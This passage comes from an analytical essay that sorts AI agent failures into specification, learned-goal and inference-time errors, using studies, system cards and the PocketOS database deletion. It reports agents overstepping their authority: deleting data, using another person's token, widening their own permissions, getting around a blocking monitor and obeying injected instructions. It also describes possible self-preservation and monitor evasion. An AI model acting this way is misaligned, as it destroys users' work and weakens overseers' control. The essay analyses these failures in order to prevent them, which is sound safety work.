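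Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, tried to separate bad reasoning from bad values without relying on random variation between runs. They measured how far a model's results fall short of the best achievable by a given standard of value. This measure counts a repeated planning error as fully as a random one. But on mathematics and programming tasks they set the best achievable result to a perfect score, so the shortfall equals the error rate. On those tasks, the measure would not distinguish a model that reasoned badly from one that aimed at something other than the correct answer.

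To find the cause, investigators have to change something and see whether the failures stop. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, an online critique, proposes two such changes. One is to repeat the relevant information just before the decision, in case the model lost track of it. The other is to give the model a way to ask for more information, in case it never looked. The critique attributes any remaining failures to the model's values, but a planning error or a missing skill could also survive both changes.

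Random variation determines how many runs such an experiment needs. If an office agent loses files in 20 percent of its runs, one safe run after the experimenter prints the folder's name is weak evidence that the change helped, since 80 percent of runs were already safe. Twenty safe runs in a row would be much stronger evidence, because they would happen only about 1 percent of the time if the failure rate had stayed the same.

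## Does each kind of failure need a different remedy?

The strongest practical argument for a third category is that inference-time failures may be fixable by changes that would not fix a bad reward or a wrong goal. For example, printing the folder's name before every command would show an investigator whether a false belief caused the deletions, and if the deletions stopped, it would also be the remedy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* already recommends different measures for mistakes than for misalignment.

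### Better scores and wider training

A specification error calls for a change in what the designers reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* recounts an experiment in which people trained a claw with feedback to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball because this looked like a grasp and people rewarded it. A second camera would probably have shown them that the claw wasn't holding the ball.

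Many tasks are too complex to oversee just by adding a camera. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore want AI systems to help people judge other systems' work, an approach they call amplified oversight. Ideally, the overseer would know everything the system knew when it produced an output, and would reward the output only if it still seemed right. The free-space agent knew what the files on the shared drive were for, so an overseer with the same knowledge would not have rewarded it for wiping the drive.

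Partial improvements in oversight can backfire, because penalizing only the misbehavior developers catch may teach a system to misbehave in ways they don't catch. DeepMind's researchers therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid using a system's monitors to train it.

The remedy for a learned-goal error is to train in different situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes another experiment, in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box took one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the experimenters supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. More careful scoring would not have helped, because the reward was already correct. The agent needed practice with spare keys, just as the old-files agent needs exercises in which some old files matter.

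Developers can't always guess which accidental pattern a system has learned, so they also need to test it in unfamiliar situations before release. More variety alone would not have fixed the claw's behavior, because the claw would have been rewarded for the same trick with a hundred different balls filmed from the same angle.

### Remedies for honest mistakes

Even perfectly informed oversight cannot prevent harm that the system did not foresee. DeepMind's researchers give the example of a system that designs a new compound without knowing that it has destructive properties. If an overseer had asked the wrong-folder agent about side effects, it would have answered honestly that there were none. The researchers propose four remedies for such mistakes:

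- More capability: a more skilled and better-informed system should make fewer mistakes.
- Avoiding extreme stakes: developers and governments can keep AI out of decisions where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic. The leaders of the United States and China, for example, have affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Shields: a separate system checks that each action is safe before it takes effect. An AI system that cooled data centers had a shield to keep it within safe operating limits.
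- Staged deployment: developers test a system in increasingly risky settings and fix problems along the way, as makers of self-driving cars do.

These remedies are weakest in the two settings where the researchers think a mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm. One is military use, where competition may push governments to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. The other is research that creates a dangerous technology, where a shield may not detect a danger nobody has thought of.

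Three more remedies suit agents that use tools, and the simplest is narrow permissions. An agent that can delete only inside the temporary folder cannot delete the accounts, even if it misidentifies its location.

Software can also require a person to confirm irreversible actions, but whether this catches the error depends on where the question gets its details. If the agent in the wrong folder writes the question, it will ask whether to empty the temporary folder, and the employee will say yes. The employee will see this year's accounts if the software instead looks up the current folder and lists its contents.

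An agent can also ask for help, but only if it notices that it is unsure. The wrong-folder agent had no doubts, and the agents Trinh and colleagues tested did poorly when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

### Tracing a tool call to its source

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, tested a shield for language-model agents. They call the failures it targets misalignment, but they mean agents without bad intent that misunderstand a user or assume too much. Many of these would count as inference-time failures. They distinguish three types of misaligned tool call:

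- Tool-level: the agent picks the wrong tool. A user asks it to request $30 from Daniel, and it calls the tool that sends money.
- Parameter-level: the tool is right but the details are wrong, such as $300 in place of $30.
- Interpretation-level: the request could mean several things, and the agent picks one without asking. A user says to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays it.

The program ProvenanceGuard checks whether each part of a tool call can be traced to the user's request, the tools' documentation or the results of earlier calls. It lets through calls that only read information. For the rest, a language model first judges whether the tool suits the step the agent says it is taking.

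The program then works out which details should come from the context, such as a recipient's address, and which need not, such as the text of an email. It looks for evidence for each detail that should. Simple inferences count, so a payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850. Finally, a language model looks for other actions that the same context would justify. The program hides the proposed call from the model so that it doesn't just find reasons to approve the call. If more than one action is justified, the program blocks the call.

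She and her colleagues ran the program on recorded agent runs, using each of 11 language models in turn as the checker. They compared it with a single prompt that defined the three types and asked the same model whether the call was misaligned. The figures are averages over the 11 models.

| Outcome | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a misaligned run, incomplete requests (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
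| Missed a misaligned run, workplace tasks (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Stopped an aligned run, incomplete requests (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Stopped a successful run, workplace tasks (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The program was excellent at detecting incomplete requests but less reliable on the broader mix of errors in the workplace tasks. On those tasks, with GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker, it missed slightly more errors than the single prompt did, though the difference could be chance. Much of the improvement came from telling the model what to look for. A longer prompt describing all the checks cut the misses to 14.7 percent on incomplete requests and 20.9 percent on workplace tasks, but it also stopped 36.8 percent of the successful workplace runs.

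The rate of needless stops is uncertain because it comes from only 34 aligned runs, and it matters a great deal when misaligned runs are rare. If 20 of 1,000 runs were misaligned and the rates for incomplete requests applied, the program would catch nearly all 20 but would also stop about 142 of the 980 aligned runs. About seven out of eight stops would then be unnecessary, and an employee who has to review that many false alarms may start approving everything.

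The program might catch the wrong-folder agent, because the error message is in the record of earlier calls. If the command to change folders had failed silently, there would be no error message to find. The program might also stop the old-files agent, since "free up disk space" leaves open which files to delete.

A wrong goal could still get past the early checks. The program takes the agent's description of its current step as given, and a delete tool fits the step "delete old files". The recorded runs did not include these descriptions, so She and colleagues had GPT-5 reconstruct them. Their results therefore don't show how well the program handles an agent whose stated plan is misleading.

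### Destructive actions in system cards

Some system cards, the documents in which AI developers describe a model's tests and safeguards, now report on accidental destruction. OpenAI's card for the GPT-5.6 models describes tasks in which testers plant a user's changes in an agent's workspace and check whether the agent overwrites them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, scored 0.83 for leaving the changes alone, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5, though an agent could get a perfect score on this measure by doing nothing. Both models scored 0.44 for leaving the changes alone and also completing the task correctly. If these scores are shares of tasks, Sol protected the user's work but failed the task 39 percent of the time.

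OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a wider range of harm. The testers put models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but always left a safe way to finish the task. They ran each model with and without a confirmation policy (instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval). The table gives the rates of unwanted outcomes.

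| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Destructive actions were the rarest of these harms, and either the policy or the newer model alone eliminated them in this test. The policy made a large difference to Sol but little to Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions. OpenAI also reports in its announcement of Astra that confirmation and automated review improved both models' results on an internal safety benchmark.

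These rates don't show why the harm occurred. An agent that deletes the wrong one of two similar files may have confused them or given too little weight to the risk. OpenAI counts both as misaligned outcomes.

OpenAI also had Astra and Sol redo the final step of 54,218 past coding tasks in a simulation. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as misbehavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI attributes such behavior mostly to overeagerness and to assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed, neither of which is simply a false belief about the state of a computer.

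### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Making an agent more competent can do harm if its goal is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns of this in the case of better predictions. Suppose one of the office agents loses needed files in 20 percent of its runs. Investigators think it may be either a wrong-folder agent whose command to change folders occasionally fails, or an old-files agent that usually fails to open the archive. If a software update made every command work, the wrong-folder agent would never lose needed files, but the old-files agent would lose them in every run.

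If p is the probability that the false belief is to blame, the expected loss rate after the update is 1 − p. This is lower than the current 20 percent only if p is above 0.8. Investigators who are 70 percent sure that the false belief is to blame are probably right, but they should still expect the update to raise the loss rate to 30 percent.

Greater persistence may have had a similar effect in practice. OpenAI found that seriously unwanted actions were more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and suspects that this was partly due to Sol's greater persistence. In one case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their running processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. A less persistent agent might have stopped when it could not find the named machines. A check like ProvenanceGuard's could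 also have helped, since the user had never named the other machines.

Some destructive acts may not be mistakes. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internal activity indicate that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive, so reminding it that an action is forbidden may achieve little. A false belief could still be part of the cause, because the model may misjudge how much damage the action will do.

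The opposite misdiagnosis usually wastes effort. If developers assume the wrong-folder agent has the wrong goal, they may retrain it on exercises that contain important files. The agent already protects such files when it knows where it is, so it may pass every exercise and still have the same fault. If the developers heavily penalize every lost file, the agent may learn to avoid deleting anything, including files the employee wants gone.

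Developers can sometimes avoid this trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and also refused far fewer requests unnecessarily.

Diagnosing failures correctly may become harder. OpenAI acknowledges that a monitor with access only to a model's actions may not be able to tell an honest mistake from a strategic one when the misbehavior is subtle. The model's written reasoning can help, but Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehavior than earlier models' did.

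### Where the remedies overlap

The diagnosis would matter much less if one set of remedies worked for every kind of failure. Training can prevent many inference-time failures. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI relied on extra cautionary instructions to stop models from overwriting users' work. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without those instructions, and Sol's avoidance score was only slightly lower than GPT-5.5's.

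Developers can also correct some specification errors by changing the prompt, without further training. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra very difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out.

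Permission limits contain damage from all three kinds of failure. An office agent that can open only the temporary folder cannot wipe the shared drive, delete an old contract or empty the accounts folder. DeepMind's researchers make the related argument that defenses strong enough to stop an adversary should also stop a mistake.

That argument works for permissions but not for every defense. OpenAI's monitors check for misbehavior partly by reading a model's reasoning. The wrong-folder agent's reasoning would look harmless because it describes emptying a temporary folder, which is what the agent was trying to do. A monitor that checked only for bad intentions would miss the mistake.

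Some failures also need stronger containment than others. A mistaken agent has no reason to resist when a check stops it, but an agent set on finishing its task may look for a way around it. One of OpenAI's tests looked at what agents did just after a second model blocked a command as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the block in 5 percent of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while Astra never did.

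Astra sometimes weakened other safeguards in the simulated coding tasks. When a user asked it to set up an hourly helper for failing code checks, it gave the helper far broader permissions than the job required and turned off approval for individual actions. Permissions reliably limit an agent only if the agent can't change them.

Asking for approval has a similar weakness. In the institute's challenges, Astra often asked for permission (81 percent) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 percent).

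Remedies that limit damage therefore overlap more across the three kinds of failure than remedies that remove the cause. Developers can restrict an agent's permissions before they know what is wrong with it, and should do so when an error could be irreversible. To make the agent work properly, they still have to find out whether it needs a better score, different training or better information.

Inference-time failures don't all have the same remedy either. More search can help a planner that overlooked a good plan, but it may harm one that makes bad predictions. The argument from remedies therefore supports separating these failures from wrong scores and wrong goals, but not treating them all alike.

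| Failure | Diagnostic evidence | Remedy | Effect if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification error | The harmful behavior earns a high score, even when the system has all the facts | Correct the score or instructions; improve oversight | A wrong goal or false belief may remain, and heavy penalties may make the system too cautious to be useful |
| Learned-goal error | The behavior earns a low score but continues when the system has all the facts | Train in more varied situations; test in new ones | If the score is wrong, the system gets more practice at exploiting it; a false belief may survive retraining |
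| Inference-time failure from a false belief | The harm stops when the system learns the missing fact | Improve skill and information; check actions before they run | If the goal is wrong, the system may pursue it more effectively |
| Inference-time failure from a missed plan | The system rates a known good plan above the one it chose | Search more widely | If the score or predictions are wrong, the search may find worse plans that look better |
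| Cause unknown | Reruns under changed conditions don't separate the explanations | Narrow permissions, confirmation of irreversible actions, staged deployment | Damage is limited, but the fault remains and the agent may find a way around the limits |

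## Which cases resist the three-way division?

Developers can match a remedy to a failure only if they can tell what kind it is. More reruns would settle many doubtful cases, but in some, people who agree on every fact still disagree about the label. A few failures fit none of the three kinds. One objection is that inference-time failure is not a separate kind, because every failure after release is a failure of training.

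### Every failure as a training failure

The objection came from a participant in an online discussion of outer and inner alignment, who argued that if an objective is right and training finds the policy that scores best on it, the resulting system is aligned, whatever goes on inside it. So when a system behaves badly after release, either the objective rewarded the bad behavior or training failed to find the best policy. This holds even in new circumstances, because a good training procedure would have prepared the system for them. By this argument, the wrong-folder agent's mistake is a training failure.

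A critic replied that training can never reproduce every situation a system will meet, so this reasoning would turn every new problem into outer misalignment. Even a problem that appeared in training and persisted would count, since the developers must have included too few examples of it. The participant who raised the objection then split the requirement in two. The objective has to reward good policies in the situations the system will actually face, and policies that do well in training also have to do well after release. Hubinger said that his definition, which they were arguing about, did not cover the training process.

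Better training would also have taught the old-files agent to keep the contract, so this objection would rule out learned-goal errors as a category along with inference-time failures. If both agents were in one category, a developer could not tell from the category whether to correct a goal or a belief.

The objection is also too strong, because even the best possible policy sometimes does harm. Suppose emptying a temporary folder has a value of 1, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that a colleague has left work there whose loss would have a value of −1,000, and the agent cannot find out. Emptying the folder has an expected value of 1 − 0.001 = 0.999, so an ideally trained agent does it, and about once in a million runs it destroys the colleague's work.

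Better training would have prevented most real failures, but that does not by itself make inadequate training their cause. Narrower permissions, a confirmation step or a colleague glancing at the screen would also have saved the accounts. If every missing safeguard defined a kind of failure, the deletion would be of at least four kinds at once. The agent deleted the accounts because it believed it was in the temporary folder, and it formed that belief during the run.

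The objection still has some force, because the agent already had a tendency to overlook error messages before the run. If it overlooks the same message in all 100 reruns, the tendency is more useful to know about than the single lapse. There can therefore be two reasonable answers to when things went wrong, even when the fault clearly lay in a belief and not in a goal.

### An objective with two readings

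A quiz for alignment researchers describes an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The system earns a reward each time programmers merge one, and throughout training they correctly merge only the useful ones. After release, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. In a longer version, the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers while it planned the farms.

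More than ten full-time alignment researchers took the quiz. Most classified the short version as outer misalignment, and almost all classified the longer one as inner misalignment. But the longer version only adds detail to the short one, so if it is clearly inner misalignment, the short version cannot be clearly outer misalignment.

The facts do not determine the label because nobody defined the objective for situations that never came up in training. The designers may have been rewarding good implementation of a feature, as judged by a programmer (R₁), or whatever makes a programmer merge (R₂). For every pull request x in training, R₁(x) = R₂(x), so training would have produced the same system either way. On the farms, R₁ is low and R₂ is high, so the failure is a learned-goal error if the objective was R₁ and a specification error if it was R₂.

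One reader objected that developers can often find out what reward they would have given by running the reward function or asking the people who gave the feedback. That works for the free-space agent, whose reward formula also applies to wiping the shared drive, but not for the farms, where the answer depends on whether the developers ask free programmers or captive ones. The same reader pointed out that a reward nobody gave had no influence on the system, so it is a strange basis for classifying its failures.

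The quiz also discusses judging only the feedback that the system actually received. If good feedback means rewarding useful pull requests and nothing else, both versions describe a learned-goal error. If it means rewarding useful pull requests written for the right reasons, the longer version describes a specification error, because the programmers rewarded deception, and the short version can't be classified until someone learns the system's reasons. Researchers therefore have to agree on a standard for good feedback before they can classify either version. Real feedback also contains mistakes, and there is no obvious number of wrongly merged pull requests at which a learned-goal error becomes a specification error.

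This indeterminacy does not affect the wrong-folder agent. An inference-time failure requires a correct specification, and the agent's designers never defined their objective for every situation either. But gaps in an objective matter only when plausible ways of filling them would score the act in question differently, and here every plausible way gives a low score to deleting this year's accounts.

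### A request with two readings

Users' requests have gaps too, and *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how coding agents fill them. In one task, a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup with the only copy of the login details for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five.

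The researchers wrote each request in two versions, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. On matched tasks, Claude Code never exceeded its authority with this statement, but did so 17.1 percent of the time without it. For each model they ran in several agent products, removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points.

These results suggest that the agents were not set on overstepping, but the statement both completes the user's instructions, which would fix a specification error, and corrects the agent's belief about what the user wants, which would fix an inference-time failure. Qu and colleagues argue that the statement also changes the task, because the agent can check its actions against it instead of working out the limits itself.

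A more informative test would leave the request unchanged and add a note to the folder explaining that the backup is the only copy. If the agent then kept the backup, it had probably been wrong about the file. To test whether the request was defective, the experimenters could give it to competent people. If nearly all of them kept the backup, the request was clear enough and the agent misread it. If they split evenly, the request was defective. Results in between would be inconclusive. A bad enough misreading also raises Kosoy's question of whether a system is mistaken about its user or pursuing something else.

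The software around the model also affects how often it oversteps. With the same weights, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 percent of runs in one agent product and 27.7 percent in another. Rates were lowest in OpenHands, which asks before it continues, so part of the fault may lie in a design decision about when to ask. *SNARE* (2026) reports that agents overstepped on about one in five tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model. Its tasks came from a search for situations that provoke overstepping, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

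### Instructions from a stranger

Text that misleads an agent may also come from someone other than the user. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or email, and an agent that reads it may obey. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

An agent can follow a stranger's instructions without making an error. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that follows a recipe's direction to bake at 350°F. The paper counts an action as the result of an injection only if an unauthorized source prompted it and it does not serve the user's task. Both conditions are met when an agent summarizing emails follows an instruction in one of them to send out customer data.

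It can be hard to judge whether an action serves the task. Suppose a recipe page tells the assistant which of the user's payment methods to use. Siu and colleagues call obeying this a security violation, but their formal definition of a secure action would allow it, because paying for ingredients serves the task and the definition lets an outside source prompt any action that does. In another example, the assistant buys a skillet because the recipe recommends a brand of pan. They class this as drift from the task rather than an injection, since nobody told the assistant to buy anything.

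In the case of the leaked customer data, the user's request was sound, but the agent briefly pursued the attacker's goal. It may have mistaken the attacker's words for the user's, which would be a false belief. Or it may have known their source and obeyed anyway because training taught it to obey any instruction, which would be a learned-goal error. Experimenters could test this by marking each piece of text with its source. The agent should then stop obeying the attacker if it had been confused, but continue if it obeys everybody. Removing the attacker's sentence and rerunning the agent would only confirm that the sentence triggered the leak.

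Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model involved in the PocketOS deletion, against an automated attacker that had up to 200 tries at each aim. In coding tasks, the attacker achieved 70 to 88 percent of its aims against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 but none against Opus 4.6, so developers can greatly reduce this weakness. But when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, an attacker achieved 79 to 86 percent of its aims.

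Anthropic used a stronger attacker for the screen tests, so the screen and coding results are not directly comparable. Still, a model with a general goal of obeying strangers should have obeyed them while coding too. The pattern makes more sense if the model was bad at recognizing when words on a screen came from a stranger, or if it had learned to be cautious only when coding.

### Goals that change after training

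An agent's goal might also change without an attacker. The alignment researcher Seth Herd imagines a near-future agent that starts out helpful and ethical. It works on long tasks, remembers some of its conclusions, and has learned to check whether each subgoal serves a larger goal. Eventually it may ask what its user's goal is for. Its deepest goals are only implicit in its weights, so it has to work them out, perhaps by imagining situations far from its training, such as ruling the world. Its good behavior may not carry over to those situations. If it stores its conclusion in memory, a single line of reasoning could affect everything it does afterward.

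Herd presents this as a risk rather than a confident prediction. One reader objected that people can question why they get thirsty but cannot decide to stop being thirsty, and that training may have made following instructions just as basic to language models. Herd answered that hunger strikers reason their way to goals that override their original drives. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiment that directly tested the effects of a model reasoning about its goals.

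Suppose a long-running agent stops doing what its users ask. If its reasoning revealed a goal that was already in its weights, this is a learned-goal error that took a long time to appear. If the reasoning produced the goal, the error arose at inference time. Researchers could start many copies from the same weights and give them different tasks and reading material. If the copies ended up with different goals, their experiences would be the better explanation. If they ended up with the same goal, it probably came from the weights, though they could also have all been persuaded by the same argument.

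*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a change that more clearly happens at inference time. A system with largely benign motives might adopt a bad goal in a rare situation that pre-release testing did not cover, and the goal might then spread to other running copies through what they write and read. Redwood considers this the most plausible near-term way for an AI system to end up consistently working against its developers.

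The evidence so far is limited. Redwood Research cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. This suggests that a strange trait can spread after release, but adopting a name is very different from pursuing a plan. In May 2026, Redwood Research thought the dangerous version was still quite unlikely because models were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning, but it expected the risk to grow.

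If it happened, this failure would fit none of the three categories. It would not be a learned-goal error, because the system learned a good goal in training. It would not be an inference-time failure either, because the goal itself went wrong. Gopher picked up a habit of always asking a question first from its prompt, which is a harmless example of a goal error that arises at inference time. In-context reward hacking may sometimes be an error of this kind too.

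### The rival diagnoses of PocketOS

There are several diagnoses of the deletion of PocketOS's live database, and some place the fault outside the agent. One places it in the agent's rules. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent later quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a cloud storage volume is not a git command. Read literally, the rule did not cover what the agent did, which suggests a specification error. But most people would infer that a ban on lesser destruction also covers greater destruction, and the agent made the same inference in its own explanation.

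Anthropic had seen similar behavior before it released Claude Opus 4.6. During internal use, the model needed access to a code-hosting service. It found a token that it knew belonged to someone else and used it instead of asking its user to log in. Anthropic describes the model as "at times overly agentic or eager", and reports that prompting could correct some of this in coding but did not reduce it when the model operated a computer through its screen. This supports classifying the behavior as a learned-goal error, because the model seems to have learned to put finishing a job ahead of staying within its authority.

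*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, combines several explanations for the deletion. The agent's interpretation of its task drifted until deletion seemed a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated. Agents also often misunderstand the difference between a live system and a test copy. Abdelwahab acknowledges faults in Railway's design too. The process for creating tokens made it easy to grant too much access, and a command sent by a program deleted a volume immediately, whereas users had 48 hours to undo the same action on Railway's website. Railway has since added the delay to commands from programs.

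People also disagreed about who was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent. Baba Aissa's *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026) reports that many people online blamed Crane.

| Diagnosis | Category | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The rule mentioned only git commands | Specification error | Extend the rule to all destructive actions |
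| The model put finishing the job ahead of its authority | Learned-goal error | Tell the agent that the token is only for managing domains, and see whether it still uses it |
| The agent thought it was deleting only test data | Inference-time failure | Label the volume as live |
| The token and the cloud service allowed too much | None | Narrow the token's permissions, which should block the deletion whatever was wrong with the agent |
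| The founder relied on the agent too much | None | None, because this is a judgment about responsibility |

Several of these diagnoses could be right at once. Taking the token, choosing to delete and misjudging what the deletion would destroy may each have had a different cause, so a single label for the whole incident could be misleading even if investigators knew everything that happened.

### Two questions in place of three categories

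Many of these cases are hard to classify because each of the three categories combines a type of fault with a time when it usually arises. An alternative is to ask separately what was wrong (the specification, goal, belief, search or execution) and when that fault arose (in design, training or inference).

The division needs a rule for dating faults, or the objection about training would return. A workable rule dates a fault from when it first existed, not from when something made it likely. The old-files agent had its wrong goal by the end of training. The wrong-folder agent formed its false belief about its location during the run, although its tendency to overlook error messages existed before the run.

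Pairing five types of fault with three times of origin gives 15 combinations. In their usual forms, the three categories cover only five: a wrong specification from design, a wrong goal from training, and a fault in belief, in search or in execution at inference time.

| Case | What was wrong | When it arose |
|---|---|---|
| Free-space agent | Specification | Design |
| Old-files agent | Goal | Training |
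| Wrong-folder agent | Belief | Inference |
| Pull-request system | Goal or specification, depending on how the objective is completed | Training or design |
| Casual request to clean up a folder | Specification, or belief about the user's wishes | Inference |
| Hidden instruction, if the agent mistakes its source | Belief | Inference |
| Hidden instruction, if the agent knows its source and obeys anyway | Goal | Training |
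| Agent that reinterprets its goals | Goal | Training if reasoning reveals the goal; inference if reasoning produces it |
| Bad motives that spread after release | Goal | Inference |
| Hopper that plans 20 steps ahead | Search | Design |
| PocketOS: taking the token | Probably goal | Probably training |
| PocketOS: misjudging what the deletion would destroy | Belief | Inference |

The clearest gain is that bad motives arising after release can now be classed as inference-time goal errors. Testing before release might find a bad goal that came from training, but it cannot find one that does not exist yet, so developers would have to keep checking the system while it runs. The description of the hopper also improves. It fell while running, but its designers had set the 20-step limit beforehand, so the remedy is to change the design.

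Separating the questions also helps show what evidence is missing. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 preferentially deleted files about AI termination. This looks like a goal of self-preservation, but analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it may have believed the files were fake, according to an assessment that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and Anthropic found largely fair. Either explanation would produce the same deletions, so investigators needed evidence from inside the model to judge whether a goal or a belief caused them.

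The scheme has two drawbacks. It still gives two answers for the pull-request system, because the designers never fully defined its objective. It also gives investigators more to disagree about. If two investigators agree in 90 percent of cases on what was wrong and in 80 percent on when it arose, and these agreements are independent, they agree on both in only 72 percent of cases.

The times at which errors arise can also overlap. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a malicious document and stores a false note that a user has administrator privileges. In a later session, it relies on the note to give the user access to a database. The false belief arose at inference time, possibly long before the harm. If developers later train a model on the agent's records, the same belief may end up in the weights.

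Finally, the scheme does not cover some of the faults in the PocketOS case. The token's excessive permissions and the lack of a delay were design faults, but they were not in the agent's specification, goal, belief, search or execution. A sixth type of fault, "missing safeguards", would cover them. But it would also cover every confirmation step that nobody added and every colleague who did not look at the screen, which would blur the difference between what caused a failure and what could have prevented it.
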